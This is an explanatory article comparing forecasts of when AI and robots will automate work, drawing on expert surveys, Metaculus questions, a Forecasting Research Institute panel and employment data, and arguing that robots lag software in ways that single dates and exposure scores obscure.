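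The distinction between programmers and developers has held up better. In the US job classification, programmers mainly turn specifications into code, while developers also work out what users need and design the program. AI has automated writing code much more than deciding what to build.

An 85% probability means that the model classified a job as automatable with fairly high confidence, but it doesn't indicate when the job would be automated. Frey and Osborne gave only a rough period for the most exposed jobs, "perhaps over the next decade or two", which ends in 2033. They also estimated what would become technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs. Their best-known number, 47%, is the share of American employment in occupations with a probability above 70%, but people often quote it as a forecast that 47% of jobs will disappear.

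### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers for dates. In May and June 2016 they surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. The survey was the first in a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, with other institutions.

Each of 32 tasks went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Half of the questions asked in which year a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave respondents three years and asked for the probability in each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median in the table is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

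| Task | Median forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Mid-2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote such code in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Start of 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a score above the best human's in November 2025 |
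| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | No public demonstration |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | Late 2024 | No public demonstration |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | Spring 2028 | Probably feasible since April 2026 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Open; Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 |

The three screen tasks were achieved about three, three and 24 years earlier than forecast. Codex had seen many sorting programs in training, so a strict judge might date the Python milestone a year or two later. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested its model on the 2024 Putnam problems almost a year after they became public, but the model scored 118 out of 120, far above the best human score of 90.

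The forecasts for robots were wrong in both directions. Laundry folding is nearly five years late and LEGO about two. The laundry delay is hard to blame on a lack of interest, because several companies have worked on the task for years. DYNA's robot folded napkins, which are easier than most laundry, at a claimed 60% of human speed. The 5 km running milestone seems to have arrived about two years early, although nobody has staged the race. In April 2026 a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human record of 12 minutes 35 seconds.

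Researchers thus overestimated progress on robot hands and underestimated progress on robot legs. This fits the limits of simulators, which are much better for training robots to walk than to use their hands. Simple Python coding came at least five years before laundry folding, although the median respondent had expected laundry folding to come two and a half years before the coding.

The table covers only six of the 32 tasks, plus truck driving, which the survey treated as an occupation. Not every screen task arrived before its forecast date. Respondents expected AI to match human telephone bankers "without annoying customers more than humans" by mid-2024, which may have been too early given how many customers still avoid company chatbots.

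The same researchers also forecast dates for whole occupations, and made a much larger error about the order. The table shows their median forecasts in years from 2016, grouped by the region where they had studied as undergraduates.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |

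In every region, the respondents expected AI to take over truck driving at least 65 years before their own job. Their combined forecast for truck driving was 2027, the same year Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher.

### How the researchers' dates moved

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of researchers who had also answered one in 2016. They expected many milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016, but their dates for human-level AI had barely changed.

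In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it in less than a year. Of the 32 tasks also included in their 2022 survey, 21 had earlier forecast dates and 11 had later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier (a slippage of roughly −1). The forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 (a slippage of roughly −13).

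It is odd that the forecast for when AI can do everything moved so much more than the forecasts for individual tasks. AI can't do everything until it can do the slowest tasks, so large changes in the forecasts for a few of those could explain some of the difference. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a general change of mood would affect answers to an abstract question more than answers to one about folding laundry. The 13-year shift is therefore not good evidence about any particular kind of work.

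Even in 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to do some manual work sooner than some of their own. They expected it to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, or about 2040, and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category, with 91 answers. Science, healthcare, management and the arts followed, so no category of manual work was in the top five. Perhaps people see the difficult parts of their own jobs more clearly than those of other people's jobs.

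Roboticists, who might be expected to know better how hard physical work is, gave only slightly later forecasts than other AI researchers. A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked them an almost identical question about when machines will outperform people at everything. Their median answer was 2065, compared with 2061 for other AI experts and 2057 for the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. These differences of four and eight years are small next to the 44-year gap in the 2016 survey between respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America.

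Forecasts also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two. This difference could hide a lag of a few years between screen work and robot work unless a survey words both questions the same way, as this one did for its individual tasks.

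Physical work may also help explain why researchers put the full automation of occupations 69 years after the automation of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents pictured physical manipulation when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. If so, part of the 69-year gap reflects how far respondents expect robots to trail software. But the survey can't separate this effect from those of two other differences: the question about occupations had respondents consider truck drivers and surgeons first, and it didn't include the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

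The researchers agree less than the averages suggest. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and reports that a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of only 15%, although the journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups responded at similar rates.

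### Two Metaculus questions, one with a robot

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and only the second requires a robot. "Weakly general AI" is a single system that passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a test of language understanding and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learns to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer questions in many academic subjects, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

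In August 2025, the median date for the system with the robot was about five years and three months later than the date for weakly general AI, the system without one. By late July 2026, the medians were October 2032 and August 2028, and the gap had shrunk by about 13 months to four years and two months. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more hopeful about robots, because the gap also shrinks when the date for weakly general AI moves later.

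The four years are not a forecast of how far robots trail software, either. The harder question also has a harder Turing test and a programming test, and AI must meet every condition. If the conditions are independent, the chance that AI has met all of them by year t is the product of the separate chances:

P(all by t) = P₁(t) × P₂(t) × … × Pₙ(t)

Suppose forecasters see a 50% chance that AI will pass the two-hour test by 2030, and the same chance that it will build the car by then. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%, so the median for the whole question would fall after 2030 even though the median for each part is 2030. In practice the conditions are related, so the effect is smaller, but each extra condition can still widen the gap even if forecasters don't expect robots to take longer.

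The gap between the dates can also understate how far robots lag. The easier question takes its Turing test from the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. An AI system may be able to pass long before anyone arranges a suitable test, and forecasters who allow for that delay will give a later date for the easier question.

Metaculus's dates for household robots suggest that the model car requirement does matter. In late 2025, the platform's median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, close to the date for the system that must build the car. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 74% chance to a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 before 2030, but that question doesn't require the robot to be reliable.

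### The expert panel's AGI and its three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. Its panel considered a commercial AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

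The date would be later without the "if". For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their unconditional median is therefore around 2057.

So the experts expect an AI without a body some 18 to 25 years later than Metaculus users expect one that can build a model car. The panel's AI has to beat professionals in law, medicine and management, while the Metaculus system has to pass four tests, and the two groups may simply have different views of AI. Either way, the choice of forecasters and the difficulty of the milestone can change a date by far more than adding a robot does. The panel itself expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks by 2030, some 20 years before its AGI date, and neither milestone involves robots. Comparing a screen-work date from one source with a robot date from another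 is therefore a poor way to measure how far robots lag.

In 2025 the institute tried to cover everything in one question. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked which scenario panelists would then choose as the best match. Even the slow scenario mixes both kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Slow progress by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Programming | AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours |
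| Customer service | AI can resolve most complaints |
| Household robots | They load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional help |
| Self-driving cars | Better than in 2025, but none can drive everywhere |

Critics objected that the question doesn't let forecasters give separate answers for software and robots. If by 2030 agents did nearly all freelance programming but no robot could manage an unfamiliar dishwasher, software would have passed the slow scenario and robots would not have reached it. One panelist might choose "moderate" because of the software and another "slow" because of the robots, although they agreed on every fact. The institute had told panelists that progress might be uneven and that they should choose the best overall match. One researcher defended the question as a compromise between completeness and length, and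 pointed out that narrower questions in the same survey are easier to check. The compromise is reasonable for a general picture of 2030, but readers can't work out from the answers how far forecasters expect robots to lag behind software.

Critics also thought progress in the slow scenario was too fast for it to be the lowest option. Metaculus users, who tend to expect rapid progress, did not expect a general household robot until 2032, though the robot in the scenario needs more help than the one they were forecasting.

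The results were also easy to misread. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The Forecasting Research Institute first published these shares as probabilities. But a forecaster certain that the panel will split evenly between two scenarios gives the same answer, 50%, as one who thinks the whole panel is equally likely to choose one or the other. After the criticism, the institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

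### Altman's sequence: agents, insights, robots

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year. He said that systems that can work out new insights would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

Altman was most confident about agents and least confident about robots, and he put them two years apart, a shorter lag than the Metaculus gap. However, his statement about agents described what he thought had already happened, so it was not a forecast. His forecast about robots is too vague to test usefully. Amazon's Vulcan was already picking items from warehouse shelves in 2025, which is a task in the real world, so by that standard his date could be two years too late. If he meant robots that dependably do ordinary household jobs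 in homes they have not seen, his date could be several years too early, because the best published result in late 2026 was Figure's 56% and the failure rate would have to fall very quickly.

### Forecasts of employment

Forecasts of employment are easier to score, because the US government counts workers in every occupation each year. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of how those numbers will change from 2025. The table gives the median forecasts on 18 October 2026. The last column shows the range that forecasters together gave a 50% chance of containing the actual change.

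| Occupation | By 2030 | By 2035 | Middle half of the forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −6.6% | −11.0% | −31.1% to +6.2% |
| Services sales representatives | −3.9% | −10.2% | −24.4% to +2.3% |
| Labourers and movers | −3.1% | −9.2% | −25.1% to +4.4% |
| All employment | −0.7% | −3.3% | −12.8% to +3.5% |

Forecasters expect the three occupations to lose almost the same share of their workers by 2035, but the timing differs more. They expect 60% of the ten-year decline for developers to happen by 2030, compared with only a third for labourers. If employment falls evenly between 2030 and 2035, labourers reach the developers' 2030 level (−6.6%) almost three years later.

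Most of the three-year delay for labourers may have nothing to do with robots. Sales representatives, who work by phone and computer and could lose their jobs without any robots, are forecast to reach the same level about two years after developers. Differences of a year or two are weak evidence in any case, because there were only 31 to 41 forecasters per occupation for 2030 and the ranges are so wide.

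The forecast for labourers doesn't require very many robots. The United States has about seven million of these workers, so a decline of 3.1% would be about 210,000 jobs, and 9.2% would be about 640,000. Removing 210,000 jobs would take about a fifth of the robots Tesla aims to make each year, if each robot replaced one person. Conventional warehouse machines could also account for part of the decline. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids still experimental because they are slow, expensive, clumsy and energy-intensive, but he sees almost no limit to what they could automate once they mature.

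According to Metaculus, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by about 3% over the decade, around six percentage points above the Hub's median for 2035. The difference is larger for programming. The Bureau projected that from 2024 to 2034, employment of software developers and testers would rise by about 15% and employment of customer service representatives, which the Hub does not cover, would fall by 5%.

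The Hub also asks forecasters what would happen if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Their median forecast for the change in total employment by 2035 is then −0.8% instead of −3.3%. Further progress in AI accounts for about 2.5 points of the six-point gap between the Hub and the Bureau. The rest must come from the spread of existing AI, causes other than AI, or the forecasters' being generally more pessimistic than the Bureau.

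The forecast decline in employment for the most vulnerable occupations has become smaller since the Hub opened. At the launch, Metaculus reported an expected decline of 17.2% by 2035 for this group. In October, the average expected decline for the three occupations with the largest declines (financial specialists, developers, and lawyers and law clerks) was 11.4%. The forecast for overall employment hardly changed, while the forecasts for restaurant servers and schoolteachers changed from growth to decline.

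Forecasters can expect a lot from the technology and still predict only a small decline in jobs. Patrick Molgaard, another of the platform's professional forecasters, gives the example of people who developed photographs. Their number took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made most of their work unnecessary. Employers may also hire more software developers if AI makes software cheaper and customers want more of it. Many jobs survive because one task still needs a person.

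### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known early evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), in which the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, but not among older workers in the same occupations. In the economists' August 2026 update, employment of these young workers was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the economists don't claim that AI has reduced employment in general.

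The rival explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic, then cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Technology companies did both to an unusual degree, and they employ many young programmers. ChatGPT arrived a few months after rates began to rise, so the two causes are hard to tell apart by timing alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of its staff equally. They also found a similar pattern outside the technology sector. Both results make interest rates less likely to explain the whole gap. But a company that needs to save money may stop hiring juniors in its office jobs first, and comparing workers within a company would not remove that effect.

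Metaculus notes that the Budget Lab at Yale University does not yet see strong signs that AI is affecting employment. Both groups could be right, because the Yale researchers study how the mix of occupations changes across the whole economy, and workers aged 22 to 25 in a few exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

If the Stanford explanation is correct, AI affected employment in screen work within about three years of ChatGPT's release. The study can't test the forecasts for labourers, because it measures a job's exposure to AI by what language models can do.

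### Why an exposure score is not a date

Researchers usually calculate exposure by dividing an occupation into tasks and judging how many of them AI could do or help with. Robot-exposure scores use the same method for lifting, carrying, sorting and other physical tasks. If robots could do eight of a job's ten tasks, for example, its score might be 0.8.

Even if warehouse pickers and home carers both score 0.8, robots could spread among pickers within a few years and take decades to reach carers. Pickers work in closed buildings where the owner controls the shelves, and each handles thousands of items a day, so a company can recover the cost of a robot quickly. Carers work in other people's homes, where a mistake can injure someone. To turn the score into a date, a forecaster would need to know at least four other things: how fast reliability is improving, how much reliability the job requires,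 when a robot will cost less than a person, and how many robots factories can build by then. The two remaining tasks may also keep a person in the job. For example, a carer who only has to lift the patient out of bed still has to come to the house.

The score also depends on which technology researchers have in mind. Measures based on language models rate warehouse work as barely exposed because a chatbot can't lift a box, but a measure based on robots would rate it much higher. Metaculus says that exposure ratings are usually not meant as predictions, and its forecasters depart from them in both directions. They expect robots to displace some warehouse workers by 2035 despite the low rating. Teachers have a high rating, but the forecasters expect only a 4.8% decline because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom.
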